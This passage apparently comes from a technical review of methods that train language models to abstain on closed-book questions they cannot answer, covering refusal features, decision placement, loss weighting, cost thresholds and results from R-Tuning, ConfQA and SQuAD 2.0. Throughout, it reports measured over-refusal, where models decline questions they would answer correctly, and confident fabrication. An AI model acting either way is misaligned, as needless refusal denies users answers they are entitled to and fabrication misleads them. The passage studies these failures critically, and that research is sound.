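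Each feature corresponds to a direction *d* in the space of activations. To change a feature's strength, the researchers replace an activation *x* with *x* + *αd*, where *α* sets the size of the change. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smallest chat model, which has 2 billion parameters, 100 questions about unknown names and counted how often it refused for lack of information.

- With the unknown-name feature strengthened, the model refused almost every question. The same change also made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player.
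- With the known-name feature strengthened, it refused slightly less often. It had refused to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, and it now invented an answer.
- With the unknown-name direction removed from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply.

The changes were large, with *α* about twice the typical size of the activations. Changes of that size might disturb any model, so Ferrando and colleagues also strengthened ten random features by the same amount for comparison. Removing the direction from the weights adds nothing to the activations, so the effect of removing it is better evidence that the model normally uses the feature. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

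The features also affect recall. Some of the model's attention heads copy facts from the position of the name to the position where the answer will appear, and these heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the heads attended less to known names too.

Asking the model directly worked much less well. When asked whether it was sure it knew a person, film, city or song, the 2-billion-parameter model favoured "yes" even for unknown names. Changing the features shifted this preference only slightly. A developer who asks a small model for a Y or N is therefore likely to get too many Ys, even though the model has features that distinguish known names from unknown ones.

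### A refusal that recognition switches off

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related mechanism, based on tracing how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model at the time. In the paper's account, reported in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model declines to answer by default. If it recognises the subject of the question, features for known subjects suppress that default and it answers. Maxim AI's *Tracing the Thoughts of Claude* reproduces one of Anthropic's comparisons, in which the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but refuses one about an unknown person called Michael Batkin.

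The mechanism produces a fabrication when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact the user asked for. Recognising the name switches off the refusal, so the model has to answer without the fact. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model doesn't know the answer to a question about him.

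This would explain why a model can decline to answer a question about an obscure person yet invent details about a famous one. In Anthropic's account, the model declines unless it recognizes something in the question, and a familiar name is enough. This differs from the usual view, in which a model abstains when it detects a gap in its knowledge.

### Judging before and after the answer

A model could instead write an answer and then judge it. Kadavath and colleagues tested this too, by showing models their own answers and asking for the probability that each was true. The answers a model rated above 50% were substantially more accurate than its answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. Models judged an answer even more accurately when they first saw several of their own alternative answers.

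*CALIBER* (2026) explains how a model's judgement before answering differs from its judgement afterwards. Let *x* be the question, *z* the model's written reasoning, *ŷ* its answer, and *c* = 1 if the answer is correct. Before answering, the model estimates P(*c* = 1 | *x*), the chance that it will answer the question correctly. Afterwards, it estimates P(*c* = 1 | *x*, *z*, *ŷ*), the chance that the answer it gave is correct.

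Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 6 of 10 runs. Before it answers, the best possible estimate is 60% on every run, because even perfect self-knowledge would not reveal which four runs will fail. After it answers, a perfect judge would give 100% to the six correct answers and 0% to the other four. *CALIBER* therefore recommends training the earlier judgement to predict the model's success rate on the question, and the later one to predict whether the answer is correct. The example also implies that deciding in advance works best on questions that a model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

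Judging afterwards seems to help less in practice than this reasoning implies. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that open and closed models stated before and after answering, using 1,800 questions in each subject area. In nearly all comparisons, the later judgement was better calibrated and predicted correctness better, but usually by a modest margin. The largest gains were in mathematics, where working through the problem reveals how hard it is. A short factual answer involves no such work, so judging in advance is probably less of a disadvantage there.

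A judgement made after answering can also be biased, because models tend to find their own answers plausible, as Kadavath and colleagues noted. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests for this by presenting the same exam answer either as the model's own message or as the user's, and finds the overconfidence described in its title. A decision made before answering avoids this particular bias because there is no answer yet to favour.

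### Reading the first words of the reasoning

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) examined a model after it had begun to reason but before it stated an answer. The experiment also shows how easily this kind of test can go wrong. Kirin used a small model from the Ouro family that passes each word through the same 48 layers four times. The main task was a set of logic puzzles in which the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

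Earlier versions of the paper described the probe as strictly "pre-answer" because it read only the text before the final answer line. Kirin found that 56% of the usable responses had stated the correct conclusion before that line. On a second task, school maths problems, a limit on response length had cut off many correct solutions, which then counted as wrong. Doubling the limit raised the share of answers marked correct from 61% to 94%.

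Kirin therefore repeated the logic test on 599 new puzzles, with the probe reading only the question and the first 48 tokens (words or parts of words) of responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a predictor based on the probabilities of the words the model had chosen. The original labels were based on the model's last answer, but the model often kept writing after it had answered. When Kirin based the labels on the first answer, the probe scored 0.777, but a separate language model that Kirin had trained to make the same prediction from the visible text fell from 0.770 to 0.523. Such a large drop suggests that the test may be too small to give reliable scores, since it had only 45 wrong answers with the old labels and 29 with the new ones.

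Difficulty accounted for much of the result. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, the probe scored 0.683, and a predictor based on word probabilities and simple facts about the puzzle, such as the length of the proof, scored 0.681. Combining the two gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the predictor alone. The 95% confidence interval for that gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the activations may have added nothing. When Kirin repeated the analysis with 31 different random groupings of the data, the interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

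To eliminate differences in difficulty, Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect response to the same puzzle. The probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and a simple word-counting program that read the same text did so in 75%. The probe did well only on pairs where the wrong answer came first, which suggests that both methods detected that the model was about to answer too soon. The same test was inconclusive on a sister model (57%) and on maths problems (53%).

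This is weak evidence that a model can judge its own knowledge, and most of it concerns what happens after the model has started working on the problem. When the probe was given only the logic question, it predicted little beyond the question's difficulty. The puzzles also supply every fact needed to solve them, so the result is little evidence about whether a model can tell if it remembers something.

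### Familiarity with the topic

The most serious objection to this approach is that the signal may reflect how familiar the topic is, not whether the model knows the specific fact. A decision based on familiarity would catch questions about invented people but miss false claims about famous ones.

The name features are especially open to this objection. Models like Gemma process text from left to right, so the activations at a name can't depend on the words that follow it. If a question mentions LeBron James before asking for his birthplace or his shoe size, the feature at his name is identical in both cases. Ferrando and colleagues also discarded the names about which the model got just one fact right, where it is likely to recognise a name without being able to supply a given fact about it.

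*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai in Arabic. Changing the recognition features still had its usual effect, so they apparently respond to the tower being familiar, whether or not the stored location is right.

Signals read at the end of the question could in principle be more specific, because the model has by then processed all of it. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature at that point that separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732, with refusals excluded. In ordinary text, the feature responds to statements that something is undisclosed or under investigation, which suggests that it represents missing information. But the test questions included both known and unknown names, so familiarity with the names alone could explain some of the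 separation.

Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of models A and B answers part of the objection. A question has the same general difficulty for both models, so difficulty can't explain why each gave higher estimates to the questions it got right. Familiarity could still explain it, since the two models were trained on different text and would know different topics well. The probes in *No Answer Needed* transferred to new sets of questions, but this result is equally ambiguous, because famous topics are easier in almost any set.

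Better evidence comes from another experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, which kept the question fixed and changed the information supplied with it. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. The estimate rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although nobody had trained the model on questions with documents. On maths problems, correct hints raised the estimate more than incorrect ones, and hints from other problems lowered it. The estimate therefore depends partly on whether useful information is available. But incorrect hints still misled the model to some extent, and information in the prompt may be easier to detect than information in the model's memory.

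A more direct test would vary the fact while keeping the name fixed. Researchers could choose people about whom a model can reliably answer some questions but not others, and measure whether the signal separates the two kinds of question for each person. None of these experiments reports that comparison, so it remains uncertain how much of the measured self-knowledge would still appear in such a test.

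Familiarity is still a useful signal for abstention, since it can stop a model from inventing a career for someone it doesn't recognise, such as Wilson Brown. But training a model only on famous and invented names would teach it to say it knows the answer whenever it recognises the name. The training data should also include questions about famous people that the model gets wrong, so that it learns that recognising a name doesn't mean it knows the answer.

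## How the two steps combine into one pass

Once a developer has labels for what a model knows, they next choose where to make the decision about whether it knows an answer. A second model can make the decision, or the answering model can make it in a separate call or write it just before or after the answer. This choice determines what information the decision can depend on.

### Four arrangements

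When the two steps use separate models, the first is a filter that passes on only the questions it accepts. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys such filters along with other ways for a model to decline a prediction. A filter works with any answering model, and the answering model doesn't have to run on rejected questions. But the filter's only input is the question, and developers typically use it just to detect inputs unlike the training data, which for factual questions amounts to testing whether the question is familiar.

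A filter can do better if the developer trains it on the answering model's record of right and wrong answers. In the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, model B predicted model A's success as well as A itself did. The filter may still accept a question that the answering model can't answer. This becomes more likely each time the developer updates the answering model without retraining the filter.

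A developer who calls one model twice, first for the decision and then for the answer, needs only one set of weights. But the model reads the question twice, and the second call has no access to the first unless the developer copies the decision into the new prompt. The model can therefore decide that it knows the answer in the first call and reply "I don't know" in the second. The two calls also use different prompts, which can affect whether the model answers correctly.

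In a single pass with the decision first, the model writes Yes or No and continues with the answer only after a Yes. Language models write from left to right, so the decision can depend on the question but not on the answer. This arrangement uses the fewest tokens. If the decision takes one token and the answer nine, a model with the 64% coverage of the earlier example writes an average of 1 + 0.64 × 9 ≈ 6.8 tokens per question. But after a mistaken Yes, the model confidently fabricates an answer, because in training an answer always followed a Yes.

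Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, built a model of this kind by starting every training response with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and one for ordinary replies. The model learned to write the token and then the matching kind of text. Jain and colleagues warn that the text may not always match the token, and they measured refusals by having another language model read the responses.

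Ordinary chat models show a similar mismatch. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared these models' probabilities for the first token of a reply with the replies they then wrote, and the two often disagreed. In one MMLU subject, a model failed completely when scored on its text but did much better when scored on its first-token probabilities. A developer who reads the decision from a single token should therefore check that the text agrees with it.

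The model can also write the answer before the decision, as in R-Tuning, which adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after the answer. The decision can then depend on the answer the model just gave, though the evidence on timing suggests that this helps only modestly with short factual questions. The model writes all ten tokens every time, and the system has to hold the answer back until the model has written the decision. Otherwise the user reads the fabrication first, and may remember the date in "The bridge opened in 1932. I am unsure" better than the doubt.

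A system can also judge twice whether it can answer a question, once before finding an answer and once after. *Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zhang, Yang and Zhao, 2020) describes a system that skims the question and passage to form an initial judgement, then reads more closely to verify the answer before making its final prediction.

### Models that reason before they reply

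Reasoning models write out their working before the reply, so the order becomes question, working, decision, answer. The decision can depend on anything in the working. For example, a model might recall two conflicting dates for the bridge and therefore decide No.

The model generates the working for every question, including the ones it refuses. If the working takes 200 tokens, skipping the answer after a No reduces the average output per question only from 210 tokens to about 207.

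The working may also contain a draft of the answer, as it often did in Kirin's experiment. If the decision comes after the draft, it can depend on the answer, even though the user sees the decision first. This avoids the main drawback of writing the answer first, because the draft can stay hidden. The model can still contradict itself by expressing doubt in its working and then stating the answer as fact, and a user who sees only the reply can't notice this.

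### The joint loss

Let *x* be the question, *d* the decision and *y* the answer. When the decision comes first, the probability that the model writes both is

P(*d*, *y* | *x*) = P(*d* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *d*)

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired response. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the joint loss has one term for each step:

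*L* = −log P(*d* | *x*) − log P(*y* | *x*, *d*)

Suppose the right response is Yes followed by a certain year. If the model assigns a probability of 80% to Yes and 50% to the year after a Yes, the loss is 0.32 + 1 = 1.32 bits. This equals the negative base-2 logarithm of 40%, the probability of the whole response.

An answer usually has several tokens, and each one adds its own term. Training software commonly averages the loss over tokens, so with one decision token and nine answer tokens it becomes

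*L* = (1/10) × [−log P(*d* | *x*) − log P(*y*₁ | *x*, *d*) − … − log P(*y*₉ | *x*, *d*, *y*₁ … *y*₈)]

The decision token gets a tenth of the weight in the loss and the nine answer tokens get the rest, although the decision alone determines whether the model abstains. This imbalance matters because both steps use the same parameters, so training can't perfect each one separately. When an update would improve one step and worsen the other, the answer tokens usually outweigh the decision. The developer can restore the balance by multiplying the decision term by nine.

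If the target for an unknown question is only "No", there is no *y* and the loss reduces to −log P(No | *x*). The question then doesn't train the answer step directly, though it can still change the model's answers through the shared weights. For closed-book questions, the lack of direct training is mostly an advantage, because the model doesn't learn to guess the answer or store a new fact that could interfere with old ones. But if the model later writes "Yes" to an unknown question by mistake, its training has not covered that case.

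These short targets can also bias the decision. Some software averages the loss within each example before averaging across examples. If an answer has nine tokens, the Yes before it then has a weight of 1/10, while a No has a weight of 1 (leaving aside the token that ends a response). If the model can't tell the questions in some group apart and knows the answers to half of them, it should give Yes a probability of 50%. With the unequal weights, the loss is lowest at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%, so a model that picks the more likely token would say No to every question in the group. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch gives Yes and No the same weight and removes the bias.

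### When answering pays

Even a perfectly trained decision needs a cut-off, which depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*c* (the penalty written as *k* earlier). If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *c*) − *c*

This is above zero when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). For *c* = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and for *c* = 3, more than 75%. Kang and colleagues taught abstention with a reward whose threshold of 0.6 corresponds to *c* = 1.5.

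The rule goes back to Chow (1957), who treated the machine reading of printed characters as a statistical decision problem, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the modern form of Chow's rule, in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct classification. The classifier abstains when the probability of its most likely class is at most 1 minus the penalty for abstaining.

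Subtracting each score above from 1 converts the scores into losses of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an abstention and 1 + *c* for a wrong answer. Dividing these by 1 + *c* gives a wrong answer a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 1/(1 + *c*). Chow's threshold is then 1 − 1/(1 + *c*), or *c*/(1 + *c*).

Hendrickx and colleagues note that the loss for abstaining should be less than 0.5, the average loss from a random guess between two classes. This means the wrong-answer penalty *c* must be above 1. With a smaller penalty, even a blind guess at a yes-or-no question is worth making. A blind guess at an open question is rarely right, so abstaining can be better even when *c* is small. With *c* = 0.25 the threshold is only 20%, but a model that knows nothing about a person would still do better to abstain than to guess a birth year.

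Some wrong answers also do more harm than others. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) extends Chow's rule to this case by giving each class its own threshold. Suppose a model must say whether two drugs are safe together, and the penalty is 1 for abstaining, 4 for wrongly answering "unsafe", and 20 for wrongly answering "safe". The model should then be at least 75% sure before it answers "unsafe" and 95% sure before it answers "safe". A model that writes its decision first can't apply these thresholds directly, because it has not yet chosen an answer. This is a good reason to put the answer first when the harm from an error depends heavily on the answer.

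Chow's rule assumes that *p* is exact. Hendrickx and colleagues consider the rule inappropriate when a model has to estimate *p* from data, and they prefer a threshold based on measured error rates. For example, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate *p* on trivia, and its estimates were far too low on story completion. Developers should therefore test several thresholds on questions like those users will ask.

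### Fixed and movable thresholds

If the penalty for abstaining is a single fixed value, and the developer knows it when labelling the training data, the model can output a hard Yes or No instead of a probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point with a penalty of 0.2, which puts the threshold for answering at 80%. The decision is then the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

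The threshold is then part of the labels. If the developer labelled a question Yes whenever more than half of the sampled answers were correct, the model has learned the rule for *c* = 1. A hospital might want *c* = 3, but the model would still answer questions it gets right 60% of the time. Those answers would score 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, whereas abstaining would score 0. To change the threshold, the developer has to relabel the data and train the model again.

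Users can adjust how readily the system writes Yes without retraining the model. The model computes the probability of the Yes token before writing it, so the system can write Yes only when that probability exceeds a threshold the user sets. But the threshold reflects the chance of a correct answer only if the training labels are suitable. With hard labels cut at one half, the probability of Yes is the chance that the model gets the question right more than half the time. For a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, this could be close to 100%, so a 75% threshold would not exclude it. Kadavath and colleagues instead labelled each question in proportion to how often the model answered it correctly. Such labels train the probability of Yes towards 60% for this question, so a 75% threshold would exclude it.

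Jain and colleagues had the model write the refusal token whenever its probability exceeded a chosen threshold. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ordinary conversations, about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 requests that resembled the refused ones but deserved an answer. On 1,379 test requests, changing the threshold changed the rates of correct and mistaken refusals without retraining. When the training data included the answerable requests that resembled refused ones, the model with the tokens also balanced the two rates better than a model trained without the tokens. The result is evidence that a threshold can control refusals, but it is little evidence about whether a model can tell what it knows, because many of the test requests were incomplete or unsafe and a model should refuse those whatever it knows.

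Jain and colleagues give the example of a user asking when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the model writes the refusal token, then explains that H. G. Wells wrote the book. With a high threshold, it replies that Orwell wrote it in 1952. A user who raises the refusal threshold gets more answers, but some of the extra ones will be fabrications. The example also suggests a way to handle false premises, because the text after a refusal token can correct the user, which a bare "No" can't do. They also trained a version with five refusal tokens, one for each kind of refusal, so a developer can adjust each kind separately.

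### Unanswerable questions in reading comprehension

Researchers were already training models in 2018 to answer questions about a document or abstain. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, released SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions to an existing set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Crowdworkers wrote each new question so that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whaling, but doesn't name the treaty. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, and a careless reader will choose the 1940 act.

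The systems of the time answered by selecting a span of text from the paragraph. They also predicted the probability that the question had no answer, and abstained if this probability exceeded a threshold the researchers tuned after training. The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. On unanswerable questions, an abstention scored full marks and anything else scored zero. The best system reached 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that always abstained. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions were exactly the plausible ones the crowdworkers had in mind.

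When Rajpurkar and colleagues generated unanswerable questions automatically, by altering words or by pairing questions with other paragraphs, the best system scored at least 83.0, compared with 67.6 on the crowdworkers' questions in the development set. A developer who trains and tests only on obviously unanswerable questions will therefore overestimate how well a system handles less obvious ones.

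Systems like these scored every possible answer and the no-answer option together, then converted the scores into probabilities that summed to 1. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Read + Verify*, argued that this makes the two tasks conflict, since too much confidence in one answer lowers the probability of no answer. They kept the shared loss and added two separate ones. One trained only the no-answer score. The other trained the system to find an answer to every question, with the plausible wrong answer as the target when there was no correct one. This was because they also added a verifier, a separate model that compared the question with the sentence containing the chosen answer, and the verifier needed a candidate answer even for unanswerable questions.

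The table gives the results on the development set, as shares of all questions, for the version without extra pretrained word representations.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer, passage had one | Answered, passage had none | Correct abstention | Abstained, passage had an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss only | 27.8% | 6.5% | 12.7% | 37.3% | 15.7% |
| With separate losses | 27.0% | 5.9% | 10.2% | 39.9% | 17.0% |
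| With separate losses and verifier | 30.3% | 8.4% | 11.8% | 38.2% | 11.3% |

The separate losses reduced wrong answers of both kinds from 19.2% of questions to 16.1%, while correct answers fell by less than a point. Refusing the same number of extra questions at random would have left about 17.6% wrong, so the improvement is real but modest. It came mainly from the no-answer loss. Without that loss, F1 fell from 69.1 to 66.1, below the 67.5 of the system with neither addition. Training the system to find answers to unanswerable questions therefore lowered F1 unless the no-answer decision had its own loss.

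The verifier raised F1 from 69.1 to 71.5, and the best version of the whole system scored 74.2 on the test set. The verifier's gain came mostly from abstaining less often on answerable questions, and wrong answers rose to 20.2%. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*c*, the system without the verifier is better whenever *c* exceeds about 0.8. Hu and colleagues tuned the threshold for F1, and a stricter one might have changed the comparison.

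None of these comparisons isolates the benefit of training the two steps together. Sun, Li and colleagues (2018) measured it in *U-Net* by training one network on both tasks and on each task alone. Joint training raised the accuracy of deciding whether a question is answerable from 67.1% to 80.2%. The F1 for finding answers, measured without the decision, was 84.8 with joint training and 85.1 without it. Joint training helped only with the decision here, although Hendrickx and colleagues expect it to help with both tasks.

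Part of the 13-point gain may instead come from better candidate answers, because the network chooses a candidate first and then uses it as an input to its decision. When Sun and colleagues trained the decision alone, the network wasn't trained to choose sensible candidates, so the decision lost a useful input. A model that decides before it answers never has this input, so it might gain less from joint training.

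Later systems generated the answer as text, which brought them close to a one-pass model. According to *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025), developers have fine-tuned models such as T5 and BART on SQuAD 2.0 to write either the answer or a special no-answer token. This format has no token for Yes, so the model chooses between the no-answer token and every word that could begin an answer. Suppose a model gives the no-answer token a probability of 40% and gives 20% to each of three wordings of the same correct answer. If the system always picks the most probable token, the model abstains, even though the total probability of answering was 60%. An explicit Yes token avoids this because it receives the full 60% before the model chooses a wording.

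## Supervised fine-tuning of both steps

Since 2023, researchers have mostly followed the same recipe for training a model to recognise which closed-book questions it can answer:

1. Put each training question to the model, once or several times.
2. Compare the answers with the reference answer, and label the question known or unknown.
3. Write a target response. For a known question this is the answer. For an unknown one it is a refusal, or an answer with an admission of doubt.
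4. Fine-tune the model on the questions and targets.
5. Test it on new questions, and count the correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tried two kinds of training target. The padding version keeps the reference answer and adds a statement that the model is sure or unsure. The replacement version swaps the answer to an unknown question for a refusal. Four other papers also used refusals: *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023), *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), *ConfRAG* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025). *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) keeps the answer and adds a special don't-know token.

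The table shows each method applied to two questions from the R-Tuning experiments. The model can correctly answer where Lion Air has its headquarters, but not where Blaine Willenborg was born (Miami).

| Method | Target for "Where is Lion Air headquartered?" | Target for "Where was Blaine Willenborg born?" |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, padding | Jakarta. I am sure. | Miami. I am unsure. |
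| Zhang and colleagues, replacement | Jakarta. | It is not known. |
| Yang and colleagues, basic version | Jakarta. | An apology for not being able to answer |
| Yang and colleagues, confidence version | I'm about 90% confident, and the answer is Jakarta. | The same apology |
| Cheng and colleagues | Jakarta. | A statement that the question is beyond the model's knowledge |
| Huang and colleagues | Jakarta. | I am unsure about the answer. |
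| Zhu and colleagues | Jakarta. | I don't know. |
| *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* | Jakarta. | Miami, then the don't-know token |

### R-Tuning

R-Tuning labels each training question based on a single answer from the model. In the padding version, each answer is followed by the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", and the model learns to reply that it is sure or unsure. One round of fine-tuning therefore trains both steps, but the finished model needs a second prompt to give its verdict, so the system asks the same question after each answer.

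Zhang and colleagues tested this version on three LLaMA-type models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and scored it by average precision. To compute this, they ranked a model's answers from most to least confident, calculated the share of answers that were correct up to and including each correct answer, and averaged those shares. If four ranked answers are right, right, wrong and right, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is 92%. If the wrong answer ranks first instead, the average precision is 64%.

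The results were mixed. On ParaRel, a set of questions about simple facts, LLaMA-7B scored 93.64 with R-Tuning and 93.32 with ordinary fine-tuning when the test questions came from the same domains as the training questions. On new domains, it scored 74.61 with R-Tuning and 78.08 with ordinary fine-tuning. Across ParaRel and MMLU, R-Tuning scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons, six of them by less than a point. The three gains of 10 to 17 points all came from the 13-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models benefit more. But in two of those comparisons, the larger model scored lower than the 7-billion-parameter one after ordinary fine-tuning, so a weak baseline explains part of the gain.

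Average precision measures ranking, so it gives no count of the fabrications a user would see. The replacement version does allow such a count. For LLaMA-13B on familiar ParaRel domains, the published rates give these results per 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42 | 58 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| R-Tuning, replacement | 38 | 6 | 56 |

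Compared with the original model, the replacement version avoids about 53 wrong answers and loses only 3 correct ones. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it avoids 28 wrong answers and loses 28 correct ones. Both comparisons are fair, and they differ because fine-tuning on reference answers evidently enabled the model to answer many questions it had been getting wrong, while the replacement version taught it to refuse such questions. Its refusals were still selective, since refusing 56 questions at random after ordinary fine-tuning would have left 29 correct answers and 15 wrong ones.

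Over-refusal was worse on harder questions. LLaMA-7B answered fewer than 10% of the MMLU questions from familiar subjects, and more than half of its answers were wrong.

With the padding version, the three models refused 87% to 99% of questions that have no answer, such as how long an invented animal lives. A model that refused every question would score 100% on this test. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* reports results on both answerable and unanswerable questions for an R-Tuning version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model expressed doubt on all the questions about invented things, but also on 94% of the answerable questions in the same set. Some of that doubt was probably justified, because a model this small won't know many of the answers.

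Zhang and colleagues also tried labelling questions by how much ten sampled answers disagreed, measured by entropy. They marked the half with the most disagreement as unsure. These labels gave higher scores than the ordinary ones in all six ParaRel comparisons, but in only two of the six on MMLU.

### How strictly to label a question as known

Yang and colleagues asked the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 8,000 trivia questions, ten times each. In their basic version, a question counted as known if the model answered it correctly at least once. When asked for the dwarf who is a chief character in *The Lord of the Rings*, the model answered Gimli three times out of ten, so the training target was Gimli. In the confidence version, the target began with a statement that the model wasn't completely sure. A third version turned the ten samples into ten training examples, three with Gimli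 and seven with an apology.

The table compares three versions against an instruction to admit ignorance. The first column covers trivia questions that neither the original nor the new model answered correctly. The second covers those the original model got right. The third covers 1,000 questions about scientific literature from 2023, which Yang and colleagues designed to be beyond the model's knowledge.

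| | Abstained, no correct answer from either model | Refused, original model was right | Abstained on 2023 literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Basic version | 47.7% | 9.9% | 34.2% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 79.9% |
| Ten examples per question | 67.7% | 15.9% | 86.2% |

The confidence version is the closest of these to Shapiro's proposal, because the model states its judgement before it answers. It uses the same known and unknown labels as the basic version, but it abstained far more often on the 2023 literature and over-refused hardly more often on trivia. The 2023 literature test is close to the educator's problem with invented references. However, the opening phrase carries more information than a plain Yes, since it distinguishes questions the model gets right 30% of the time from those it gets right 90% of the time. The experiment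 can't separate the benefit of this extra information from the benefit of deciding first.

Training on ten examples per question worked less well on unfamiliar question sets. On a set of search queries, that model refused 24% of the questions the original model had answered correctly, while the confidence version refused 14%.

Cheng and colleagues used a much stricter rule in their main experiments with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, counting a trivia question as known only if all ten of the model's answers were correct. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time passes this test only 35% of the time, so training on these labels teaches the model to refuse questions it would usually answer correctly.

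They report that their best model handled up to 79% of test questions properly, either by answering correctly or by refusing an unknown question. This figure overstates the model's performance, because refusing a question that the model gets right nine times out of ten counts as proper handling. Zhu and colleagues cite a drop in accuracy after this kind of refusal training, from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions.

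To reduce over-refusal, Cheng and colleagues added direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse response. In these pairs, the correct answer ranks above a refusal if the model knows the answer, and a refusal ranks above the model's wrong answer if it doesn't. Supervised fine-tuning only shows the model what to say, whereas these pairs also show it that refusing a known question is a mistake. This reduced needless refusals and raised the overall share of questions the model handled properly.

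They also trained a version on the labels from all ten possible cut-offs, with the cut-off written into the instruction. A developer can then make the model more or less cautious by changing the cut-off in the prompt, without retraining it.

### ConfQA

Huang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, claim in their abstract that their method, ConfQA, reduces fabrication from 20–40% to below 5%. They asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model 3,000 questions about single facts in the DBpedia database, divided equally among popular, less popular and obscure subjects. They used a larger Llama model to judge each answer. If the answer was correct, they trained the model to give the reference answer. Otherwise, they trained it to say "I am unsure about the answer". Every question, in training and in use, came with an instruction to answer only if confident.

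The models needed training because their stated confidence was unreliable. When the Llama model stated 80% confidence on CRAG, a set of simple and complex questions, it was right only 33% of the time.

The next table compares ConfQA with the original model, which was run without the instruction. IMDb is a film database, and SimpleQA is a set of difficult short questions from OpenAI.

| Test questions | Correct | Wrong | Coverage |
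|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 52.0% → 31.5% | 26.0% → 5.2% | 78% → 37% |
| IMDb | 44.8% → 32.5% | 21.0% → 4.2% | 66% → 37% |
| SimpleQA | 20.0% → 4.9% | 35.9% → 2.1% | 56% → 7% |
| CRAG | 58.7% → 39.4% | 25.7% → 4.4% | 84% → 44% |

ConfQA greatly reduces wrong answers, though on DBpedia the rate stays just above the claimed 5%. It also loses between a quarter and three quarters of the correct answers. On CRAG, refusing the same number of extra questions at random would have left about 30% correct and 13% wrong, so ConfQA's refusals were better targeted than random ones. On SimpleQA, random refusal would have reduced wrong answers to about 4.5%, so nearly all of the reduction there came from answering less often.

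ConfQA beats the original model on SimpleQA when *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer, exceeds about 0.45. On DBpedia, *c* has to exceed about 1, because ConfQA gave up almost as many correct answers as wrong ones.

Smaller models gained less. After the same training, Qwen2.5-7B still gave wrong answers to 13% of the IMDb and SimpleQA questions. On SimpleQA, its correct answers fell from 3.8% to 0.8% and its wrong answers from 74.5% to 13.1%. Random refusal would have produced almost exactly the same result, so the model had learned to refuse but had barely learned which questions to refuse.

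#### The instruction and the single-fact questions

Huang and colleagues varied the parts of their recipe one at a time. On DBpedia, the results were as follows:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with the instruction | 47.0% | 26.2% | 26.8% |
| ConfQA | 31.5% | 5.2% | 63.3% |
| ConfQA without the instruction in use | 49.0% | 17.5% | 33.5% |
| ConfQA without the instruction in training | 36.0% | 13.8% | 50.2% |
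| Training questions from MMLU instead | 8.2% | 2.0% | 89.8% |
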